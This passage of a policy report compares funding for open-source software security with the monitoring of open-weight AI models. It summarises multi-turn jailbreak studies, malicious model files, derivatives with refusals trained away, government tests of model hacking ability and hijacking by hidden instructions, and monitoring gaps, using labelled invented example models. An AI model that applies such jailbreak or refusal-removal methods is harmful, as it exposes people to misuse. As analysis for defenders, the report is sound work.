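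Some press coverage made the results sound worse than they were. VentureBeat's headline said the models blocked 87% of single attacks but only 8% when attackers persisted. The 87% is the average for all eight models, but the 8% is close to the score of the weakest, Mistral Large 2. The average against persistent attackers was 36%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* reported attack success rates above 90% "against most tested defenses", though only one of the eight models Cisco tested did that badly. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) was more careful, noting that Cisco was a vendor and had used its own tool.

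Cisco later showed that closed models had the same problem. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that had switched to a closed model because of the first report might have gained no security.

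Chang and colleagues state their commercial purpose openly in a disclaimer, where they say the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". They also warn that the results may contain errors and that the tests may be difficult to repeat. A firm that sells security products has more reason to publish a weakness than to announce that a model is safe enough without them, though this doesn't make the findings false.

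### Four possible reasons why scanning sells

A malicious file harms whoever loads it, so potential victims have a reason to pay for scanning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital downloads 200 models a year, one model in 10,000 is malicious, and a break-in would cost $5 million. The hospital's expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a scanner that prevents half of the attacks is worth up to $50,000 a year. Larch-Free mainly endangers the people whom its users target. The hospital does not use it and would gain almost nothing from a warning about it, even if the total harm were far greater. Such a warning is harder to fund than the usual public good, which gives each potential payer at least a small benefit.

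File scanning gives something close to a yes-or-no answer, though its high rate of false alarms shows that the underlying judgment is often uncertain. JFrog cites a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month that Hugging Face marked as suspicious. Still, an expert can usually settle a dispute about a file by extracting the code and reading it, and a company can block every flagged file until someone has checked it. Behavioural testing instead produces a rate, such as the 40% of conversations in which gpt-oss-20b gave in during Cisco's testing, and the buyer has to decide what rate is acceptable.

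Companies already pay to scan email attachments and software for malicious code, and Protect AI presented its model scanner, Guardian, as an extension of this. When Guardian launched in January 2024, Protect AI's chief executive complained that companies did not scan models "with the same rigor as even a PDF file" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Security teams also work from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known software flaw a number. For example, CVE-2025-1550 is a flaw that lets a model file run harmful code through Keras, a library for building models. Protect AI, which received the report through its bounty programme, says it was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. A customer comparing scanners can ask each vendor whether its product detects CVE-2025-1550.

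The same list gives researchers credit they can count. At the University of Maryland, a team led by Yunze Zhao, a second-year doctoral student, built a tool called GRIEF to test model-serving software, the programs that pass users' requests to a model and return its answers. GRIEF sends many overlapping requests, because some faults appear only when several people use a model at once. The team tested vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source programs of this kind, and found 16 flaws (Brachfeld, 2026). Some let one user's private prompt appear in another user's session, and others corrupted answers or froze the system. Developers confirmed 10 of the flaws, and four received CVE numbers.

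The project began as coursework, and the paper was still under review in July 2026, but Zhao already had ten confirmed flaws and four public identifiers to cite. Developers can fix such flaws in the software's code, and users get the fix when they update. A student who showed that Larch-Clinic leaks patients' names would probably get no public identifier, and the hospital could not fix the leak with a routine update. Cisco does tie its jailbreak tests to entries in two catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, but those entries describe types of attack rather than specific flaws in individual models.

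**File scans are cheap.** A basic scan does not need to run the model, which is how Protect AI could cover 4.47 million model versions in about six months. Behavioural tests take more computing time, and someone has to interpret the results. In slides for customers, Cisco (2025) estimates that comparing models takes three days to a week, analysing the results one to two weeks, and writing the report another one to two weeks. But Cisco sells automated testing, so it has a reason to emphasize how slow the work is, and the jailbreak tests by Souly and colleagues cost very little to run. Cost is a good explanation for why firms scan every upload for malware but don't test every upload's behaviour, though it is a poor explanation for why a hospital would not test one model.

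### What companies buy for the models they deploy

Companies do buy behavioural tests. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco both sell simulated attacks on customers' models, as well as filters that check requests and answers while a model is in use. GuruFocus' *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* names Leidos, a US defence contractor, and TELUS Digital as early adopters of the combined product, though it is unclear which parts they use. In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Portkey, whose software lets companies monitor and control their AI agents (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

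These sales help to separate the four explanations.

| | Scanning model files | Testing a model the buyer deploys | Monitoring derivatives the buyer does not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer suffers the harm | Yes | Often | Seldom |
| Result is close to yes or no | Partly | No | No |
| Fits existing budgets and lists | Yes | Partly | Poorly |
| Cheap for each model | Yes | Less so | Less so, and there are many models |
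| Companies pay for it | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |

Behavioural testing sells even though it produces percentages, fits the existing lists only partly, and costs more than a file scan, so none of those drawbacks is enough to keep a product off the market. Testing a deployed model differs from monitoring other people's derivatives mainly in who suffers if something goes wrong, so the first explanation is the strongest.

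The market evidence is not conclusive, because monitoring would also cover far more models, and cost could be the obstacle at that scale. There may also be no working method. Casper and colleagues describe limits to ancestry tracing that might prevent a firm from reliably monitoring a merged model like Willow, even for a willing customer.

### Does anyone pay to watch models they do not use?

Customers do pay for malicious-file scanning, though indirectly. Cisco feeds the results from Cerberus into the security products it sells, and customers can use those products to control which models their staff may download. Most customers will never use most of the scanned models, but they still benefit from wide coverage because they cannot predict which file an employee will download next.

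Commercial behavioural tests cover a narrower set of models. Chang and colleagues recommend testing a model for its intended business use and repeating risk assessments regularly, which a company can do only for its own applications. Even for file scans, Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Hugging Face Model* tells Prisma AIRS customers to supply the address of the model to check. The hospital could submit Larch-Clinic, but it would have no reason to submit Willow unless someone there was thinking of using it.

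Companies fund some public testing of models as marketing, regardless of who uses the models. Cisco published both of its behavioural studies, so even a small company that isn't a Cisco customer can read them. But the studies appeared six months apart and covered different models. Repeating the first test on the same eight models and their most popular derivatives would be closer to continuous monitoring. It would also be less newsworthy, especially if little had changed, and readers are unlikely to have heard of derivatives such as Willow.

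Some businesses lose money because of models they never chose to use. A bank whose customers fall for scams written with Larch-Free has a reason to pay for information about the model. But the bank would probably rather buy warnings about the scams, because it can respond to those by blocking payments. It cannot delete Larch-Free, and the scammers could switch to another model within a day.

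## What funding for open-source software after Heartbleed achieved

Open-source software had too little paid maintenance long before anyone released model weights. Since 2014, companies and governments have committed tens of millions of dollars to addressing this. OpenSSL, one of the first recipients, improved greatly after receiving funding. But the early funding did not prevent two later emergencies, Log4Shell and the XZ backdoor. Some of the work it paid for also has no equivalent for open-weight models.

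### What Heartbleed exposed

OpenSSL is a free library that other programs use to encrypt internet traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw in its code for keeping connections alive, became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw affected 24–55% of popular websites using this kind of encryption. The faulty code had been public for two years before Google found the flaw, although the "many eyes" argument predicts that flaws in open code will be found quickly.

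Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, described its finances that April in an essay reproduced by Zeus News. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Most of its income came from consulting at $250 an hour. Customers paid for particular features or certifications, and their contracts rarely covered code review, security or other general maintenance. The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on.

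Stephen Henson was the only member of the OpenSSL team without another regular job, and he lived on contract work, so Walden counts no full-time developers. By the time of Heartbleed, the project had a backlog of almost 1,500 user reports.

At the foundation's own rate, a year's donations would have bought eight hours of work. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, estimated that they would have bought about 20 hours, for more than half a million lines of code. In the week after the Heartbleed news broke, about 200 people gave a total of about $9,000, a figure that eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* also reports. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time developers and that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them. This is the pattern the public-good argument predicts.

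### OpenSSL after the money arrived

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) 17 days after Heartbleed became public. Its backers included Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014). Each company pledged $100,000 a year for three years, as IAPP's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open-Sourced Projects* reported. By the end of May, funding had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

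The CII agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. According to the Linux Foundation (2014), it also chose to support OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. Schneier, an early doubter of the "many eyes" claim, joined the advisory board.

Donations paid for two more OpenSSL developers. By December 2014, the project, which had relied on two main developers, had 15 members, and four developers had full-time funding. Walden estimates that contributors made about 46 commits (recorded code changes) a month before Heartbleed and about 122 more a month afterward. The team deleted obsolete code, adopted a style guide and began requiring a second person to approve each change. The number of automated tests grew from 42 in the version current in April 2014 to 152 in the one current in 2019.

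The project also found many old flaws. It reported 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016, compared with 64 in all the years before Heartbleed, and only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. From 2017 to 2019 it reported 22, which were less severe on average. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of security, because a low number may mean that nobody is looking. For the same reason, a hospital should be cautious about treating a lack of recorded failures as evidence that Larch-Clinic, the invented medical model, is safe.

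Walden's method compares OpenSSL's activity and code quality before and after Heartbleed, so it cannot separate the effect of the funding from that of other changes. Heartbleed also brought publicity and new volunteers, and Google later tested OpenSSL with its own tools. Walden interviewed only one developer. The funding probably mattered, since the CII paid for two of the four full-time developers and for the team's first face-to-face meeting, where members drafted their main policies. But nobody knows how far OpenSSL would have recovered on publicity alone.

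### The funds that followed

The CII is no longer active. Another Linux Foundation body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has continued its work, according to the page that presents Wheeler and Khakimov's *Census I Whitepaper* (2015). OpenSSF has mostly provided shared tools and information. Its Scorecard program automatically checks projects for signs of good practice. OpenSSF also worked with Harvard University on a census of the open-source components that companies use most. Alpha-Omega, a related project whose founding members include Google, helps manage OpenSSF's newest large grant.

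Germany's economy ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund with public money in 2022, and the fund announced a year later that it would become permanent (Sovereign Tech Fund, 2023). It is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. According to Groh and Krakenbürger, in *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, the fund had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies by late 2024, an average of roughly €390,000 each. One of the larger awards was €875,000 for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports software written in JavaScript. Linux Foundation Europe's *Sovereign Tech Fund invests EUR 875,000 in the OpenJS Foundation* calls it the largest one-time government investment in a Linux Foundation project at the time.

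| Fund | Who pays | Known sums | Main purchases | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Technology companies | $5.4m by May 2014 | Developers' time, an audit, a census of risky projects | Large improvements at OpenSSL, though other causes contributed |
| OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega | Technology and AI companies | $12.5m in March 2026 | Shared tools, a census, help for maintainers | Too early to judge the 2026 grant |
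| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | Over €23.5m by late 2024 | Maintainers' time, security work, better release systems | Completed work and interviews with recipients |

The *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase*, published by Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, gives little evidence about whether the fund's first round improved security. It is based on voluntary interviews with six of the nine projects, mainly about their experience of being funded. Recipients can explain whether the contracts were workable and what the money allowed them to do, but finding out whether the software became safer would require comparing funded projects with similar ones that received nothing, preferably over several years.

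### Log4Shell and the missing review

Log4j is a free library that records what happens inside programs written in Java. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that could look up information on other computers. The feature did not properly check the requests it received, so an attacker could send a program specially written text and take control of the system when Log4j recorded that text. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, in November 2021.

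The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the feature's security risks could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that Log4j's volunteers did not have the resources for one. The Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) did not yet exist, but the flaw remained in the code for more than seven years while companies were paying for open-source security.

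Even after the emergency, the main Log4j developers waited a long time for substantial pay. According to Shiah's *Securing the Fundamentals*, the Sovereign Tech Fund commissioned three of them to work on the software from September 2023 to the end of 2024 for €596,160. Two of them left full-time jobs to do it. Early results included a more reliable release system and a machine-readable list of the software's components, which helps users work out whether a flaw affects them.

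The grant comes to about €12,400 per developer per month. If all three worked full-time, it paid for roughly 7,700 hours. A single US government department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, more than four times as many. Earlier funding might not have prevented the flaw, since paid developers could have missed it too.

### XZ and the limits of a risk score

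The CII had tried to identify neglected projects before they caused trouble. According to the Linux Foundation, it and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for a census of open-source software. In *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, Wheeler and Khakimov (2015) scored projects from the Debian version of Linux using automatically collected data, then examined the high-scoring ones by hand. They listed xz-utils, a set of compression tools, among the riskiest programs. In their notes, they described it as vital and warned that a vulnerability "could be very serious".

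A contributor using the name Jia Tan gained a trusted role in the xz project by helping its overworked maintainer, then hid a backdoor (a secret way into other people's computers) in the software. The backdoor was discovered in 2024.

*Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (Nesbitt, 2026) examines how well the census spreadsheet predicted the next decade. The census ranked xz 254th out of 428 entries, despite the reviewer's warning. The formula assigned up to five of its 13 risk points to projects with no contributors in the past year, and xz appeared to have five contributors, although in practice one tired person did the work. Jia Tan's arrival would have lowered the risk score further, because a second active contributor counted as an improvement.

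The xz case also complicates Walden's suggestion that project activity may be a better sign of security than vulnerability counts. Activity at OpenSSL rose because paid developers and new volunteers were repairing the code, but part of the activity at xz came from an attacker.

One of the census's successes was its highest-ranked entry, libexpat, a library for reading structured documents whose maintenance seemed to have stopped. The CII funded it, and Nesbitt reports that it now has active maintainers. The library libxml2 also scored fairly high but received no comparable help. Its only maintainer stepped down in 2025 after finding that sorting through security reports without pay had become a part-time job. The census did not list Log4j because the researchers started mainly from packages installed with Debian, and Log4j is usually included inside other applications.

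A later census used a method better suited to software like Log4j. It drew on 12 million observations of libraries inside applications at more than 10,000 companies, according to ReversingLabs' *Census III study spotlights ongoing open source security challenges*. The census can show which libraries companies depend on, but funders still need to find out whether the maintainers are exhausted.

### Money after a disaster

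The CII's founders wanted to end the habit of asking for money only after a crisis, but the initiative was a response to one. Log4Shell also helped bring about the Sovereign Tech Fund, according to Shiah. ACM Queue described computer security after Heartbleed as "a game you can win only by losing first". Libexpat was an exception, because the census led to funding for it even though it had not caused a famous emergency.

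Open-weight models may not produce a disaster that attracts funding as Heartbleed did. After Heartbleed, a company could check whether it had run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. If criminals use Larch-Free, the derivative without refusals, their victims may never learn which model was involved. Even a serious harm might lead to calls for better policing or tighter release rules, but no money to monitor the remaining models.

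### Paying for people and paying for audits

Funding gave OpenSSL paid developers and an audit, and the developers' results are easier to see. The CII commissioned the audit, which took place in 2016 after two years of repairs. It reported two possible flaws that might let an attacker run code and two that might let an attacker disrupt a service. Only one of OpenSSL's public vulnerability reports credits the audit team.

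That number probably understates the value of audits. A later audit, organized by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, found two flaws that the developers fixed before releasing a new version. An audit can also recommend safer coding practices without identifying a particular vulnerability. A fair comparison with paid staff would also have to account for cost, which Walden does not report.

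Audits depend on people who can act on the results, and OpenSSL's paid team could fix the flaws, add tests and check later versions. The team also used fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Only 16 of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports list the technique that found the flaw, and all 16 list fuzz testing.

Funding an expert review of one feature might have helped Log4j most. Its developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have found the flaw. An audit of xz completed before Jia Tan inserted the backdoor could not have found it. Paying xz's maintainer, or a colleague whose identity the funder had checked, might have made the maintainer less willing to accept a stranger's help, although nobody can test this now.

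A one-time audit of an open-weight model such as Larch-Clinic would therefore be most useful if the vendor had staff to fix the problems and repeat the tests. An auditor of Willow, the untraced merger, might have no such staff to report to, but could still warn users and ask the host to remove the file.

### AI companies become funders

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF (2026) describes the money as adding to its existing programmes. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* says the money will help maintainers stay ahead of threats that AI creates.

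One reason for the grant is that AI has made flaws easier to find. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security*, maintainers face more security findings than ever. AWS cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic is describing its own product, but even a much lower number would mean a lot of work for volunteers. Some of the companies paying maintainers to handle these reports also sell the AI models that help generate them.

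When vulnerabilities are easy to find, people's time becomes more valuable, because somebody has to decide whether each report is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. The maintainer of libxml2 had already found this work too much. Grant funding alone will not solve the problem, according to the announcement of the $12.5 million itself, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security*.

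European supporters want a more permanent source of money. In May 2026, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* asked the European Commission for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* describes two possible forms: a central EU institution, or a group of member states that would provide the first money and apply for more from the EU budget. The fund would begin by identifying Europe's most critical dependencies, the outside components that its software relies on.

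The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) refers to a list of critical dependencies and an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support them. One proposed measure of success is the share of listed dependencies that receive active support. This would reveal cases like libxml2, which was on a list but did not get help, but it would not show whether the support made any of the software safer.

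### What carries over to model weights

The signatories of Nvidia's July 2026 letter compare open-weight models with open-source software. Part of the Commission's plan also treats the two together, and would count EU funding calls that include either one. The main reason to doubt the comparison, given by Casper and colleagues, is that nobody can take back a model once it is released. The comparison fits some parts of software funding better than others.

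**A census** would help funders see which models people depend on most. During Log4Shell, nobody had a full list of the products that contained Log4j, so the US cybersecurity agency built a public list with help from researchers and vendors. A similar list of products based on Larch would help hospitals respond to a newly discovered flaw, even if no corrected model existed. It would be harder to compile because Willow's page does not mention Larch, whereas Debian packages normally list the other packages they require.

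A census of models would also need different measures. Contributor counts have no clear meaning for a file of weights that nobody edits. Download counts are available but can mislead, as they do for software. Nesbitt describes a dashboard that showed 10,467 downloads in a year for curl, a tool included in every version of Linux, because it counted only the few channels that publish figures. Counts from one host would miss copies of a model that people obtained elsewhere. Funders could combine downloads with the number of known derivatives, the uses that could harm people and the date of the last independent test. After the experience with xz, they should also read reviewers' comments on models with low scores.

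Paid maintainers could repeat tests, record known flaws and warn users. A maintainer of Larch could rerun the same tests on new derivatives, just as OpenSSL's developers test each new version. If a test failed, though, the maintainer, unlike OpenSSL's developers, would have no faulty line of code to correct. Fixing Larch would require computing time to train it further, and perhaps the developer's training data. Findings like Arditi and colleagues' on refusals allow more direct changes, but so far they have been more useful for removing safeguards than for repairing them.

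Of the approaches funded after Heartbleed, shared testing tools may be the best suited to open-weight models. A test suite such as TamperBench saves many users from writing their own tests, as fuzz-testing software does. But a crash clearly shows that a program has failed, while people and AI judges often disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful. Funders would therefore need to pay for human checks as well as software. They would also need to keep the tests updated, because automated suites can miss unfamiliar flaws. Log4j's developers believed that such a suite would have missed theirs.

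Patching is the hardest part to reproduce for open-weight models. If Larch's developer trains a new version that resists the spreadsheet trick, the vendor of Larch-Clinic has to repeat the training on clinical letters and then test the result, since its answers about doses may also have changed. Willow's maker would need new versions of both Larch-Clinic and Larch-Free before merging them again, but Larch-Free's uploader removed the refusals on purpose and has no reason to help.

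Old software also stays in use, so this difference is one of degree. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Many organizations could not install the corrected version immediately. Some instead deleted the file that contained the vulnerable feature, a step with no obvious equivalent for a model. Others blocked suspicious traffic before it reached Log4j. A hospital could similarly filter requests to Larch-Clinic and check its answers until the vendor supplied a better version. This would protect the hospital's patients, but it would not affect people who run Larch-Free without a filter.

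## Who watches open-weight models continuously today

OpenSSL had paid developers who kept returning to the same code. The closest equivalents for open-weight models are two government institutes that test leading new releases, a social enterprise that publishes regular risk scores, and the security firms that scan uploaded files for malware. None of them reports regularly testing the behaviour of derivatives such as Larch-Clinic, the invented medical model.

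### An inventory of observers

The table lists organizations that repeatedly publish observations of open-weight models or their developers. A dash means that the information is missing from the publications cited in this section. It does not mean "none".

| Observer | What it watches | How often | Derivatives | Who pays, and for how long | Who has to act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
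| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Hacking ability of leading open-weight models | Public results since July 2026, no stated schedule | – | UK government; duration – | – |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Abilities, security and safeguards of leading Chinese models | At least five evaluations since September 2025 | Not in its GLM-5.2 report | US government; duration – | – |
| Concordia AI | Risk scores for models from 15 developers | Reports for late 2025 and early 2026, new version in July 2026 | – | – | – |
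| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety policies and disclosures | Editions in December 2025 and July 2026 | No, it grades companies | The institute; duration – | – |
| Malware scanners on Hugging Face | Model files | Continuously | Yes, but only their files | Security firms; duration – | Users decide whether to heed a warning |

The table is incomplete. It omits the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act; the research group Epoch AI; and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Their work could cover open-weight models, so their absence from the table isn't evidence that they don't monitor them.

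### Government tests of leading models

UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of advanced AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was its first public comparison of open and closed models. Staff tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also attacked simulated company networks. A complete attack on one network of about 20 machines takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

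The institute measured how far open models lag by looking for a closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

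The evidence that the gap has narrowed is fairly thin. It comes from two models in one field, and the institute did not publish the tests behind the earlier figure, so outsiders cannot check it. DeepSeek V4-Pro also lagged by more than the headline four to seven months on the 32-step network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

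The institute promised to keep testing leading open-weight models, starting with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23 the British institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If a company had planned its defences on the assumption that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, its plans would have been out of date within weeks.

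CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, the month it was released. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed that summer. All five evaluations cover Chinese models, and their timing seems to depend on new releases rather than a fixed schedule.

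CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a publicly funded tester can supply test results a developer hasn't published. Z.ai had released none on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over an AI agent. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers and tested all three. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

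CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The omission probably matters little for the hacking scores, since the model never refuses to write exploits anyway. It matters more for biology, where refusals did hold back some answers. An attacker could also train a derivative to be better at hacking than the original, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

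Repeated testing also needs consistent measurement. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests models on exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 lists GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark and does not explain the difference. The gap is too small to change the conclusion that Kimi K3, at 32%, is better at this kind of work, but it could distort a trend drawn through several similar models.

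Computing costs probably do not explain why the institutes concentrate on original models. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12. If no company offers a particular derivative at such prices, a tester might have to run it on its own accelerators, which a government could still afford. Skilled staff are probably scarcer, because someone has to set up each test and check that a low score doesn't come from a faulty setup.

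A national security institute also has good reason to concentrate on a few leading models, because the most capable models could do the most damage if someone stripped their safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend only light-touch measures for releases well below the frontier. But the hospital considering Larch-Clinic is worried about medical errors. A model with eight billion parameters could give the wrong dose without being any good at hacking, and neither institute would have a reason to test it.

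### Regular scores from outside government

Concordia AI, the social enterprise that wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, assessed models from 15 developers for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control. The highest risk score in each area had risen over the previous year, by between 17% (chemical) and 50% (loss of control).

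Concordia argues that one-off outside evaluations cannot track changes over time, and it has continued its own monitoring. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists a report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, and a second version of the platform, launched in July. In August, Concordia announced in the newsletter that risk scores had risen "severalfold". Because the announcement came just after the platform changed, readers would need older models' scores on the new version to tell how much of the rise came from the new version rather than the models.

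The platform also uses a research project in its regular monitoring. Its jailbreak test is StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues created to correct exaggerated success rates. In Concordia's first report, only 40% of models scored above 80 on this test, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently did so. Open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safety scores. That comparison covers the developers' own releases, and the announcement does not mention derivatives.

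The announcement also does not name a funder. Readers have some reason to ask who pays, since Concordia works with at least one developer of open-weight models. It is also hard to judge how long the platform will last without knowing who funds it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies instead of models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026. They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and the companies' own disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. The first three are major developers of open-weight models, so the institute probably has the least information about the companies that outsiders most need to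 know about.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies repeatedly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, finds that xAI and Z.AI had begun to share more about how they assess risks since the previous edition. It also describes outside reviews of companies' models as "far from independent". An index like this may push a developer to publish a policy on open releases. It would not detect Larch-Free, the derivative whose uploader trained away its refusals, because no company's policy describes it.

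### What developers document

Developers could make outside monitoring easier by reporting their own tests and marking their models so that others can recognize derivatives. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely used model families for information on both practices. Among organizations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and picked each one's most downloaded model as of October 15 that year.

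| Model family | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | One paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | One paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
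| Phi-4 | Microsoft | One paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten documented some data curation, and one reported a tampering evaluation. None mentioned provenance methods or staged release. Provenance methods help people work out where a model came from and how others have changed it. In a staged release, a developer gives a few outsiders access before everyone else.

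Casper and colleagues warn that their table is not a scorecard and that "no mention" does not mean the developer did nothing. The length of a description is no guide to whether the work succeeded, as the weak effect of data filtering on gpt-oss shows. Some of the six developers also described safety work done late in training, which may protect a model from tampering less than filtering data at the start.

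Several developers also released safeguards not counted in the table. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offer separate models, such as Qwen3Guard, that screen requests and answers.

The survey was done only once, in 2025, and what it covered has since changed. In August 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A survey of Z.AI's documentation today might therefore produce different results. Repeating the survey every year would show whether other developers had also begun staging their releases, and most of the work would be reading.

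### Hosts and the sale of Hugging Face

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't directly observe how people use the model, but it can still gather indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest studying how people abuse similar closed models, tracking derivative models on public hosting platforms and sharing early warnings with other organizations. They accept that these methods leave much of the problem unsolved and call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped".

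Tse and colleagues also expect hosts and companies that build products on the models to take over from developers in checking who users are and doing some monitoring of how they use the models. But a host cannot see how someone uses a model after downloading it to a private computer. In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and state which uses they prohibit.

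Finding uploads that break the rules is also difficult. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the number of models, their varied designs and the constant arrival of new ones. File scanners would pass Willow, the untraced merger of Larch-Free and Larch-Clinic, and a search for Larch's derivatives would miss it. To catch it, the host would need to run Willow or receive a complaint from someone who had. If the host then deleted the file, the uploader could repost it under another name or on another host, such as ModelScope.

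Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may change how much of this work Hugging Face does. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company and promised to leave the platform open, The Next Web reported. It had already launched an alliance for the security of open models in July. Nvidia has far more money and computing power than an independent host, so it could afford to run a short behavioural test on every popular upload.

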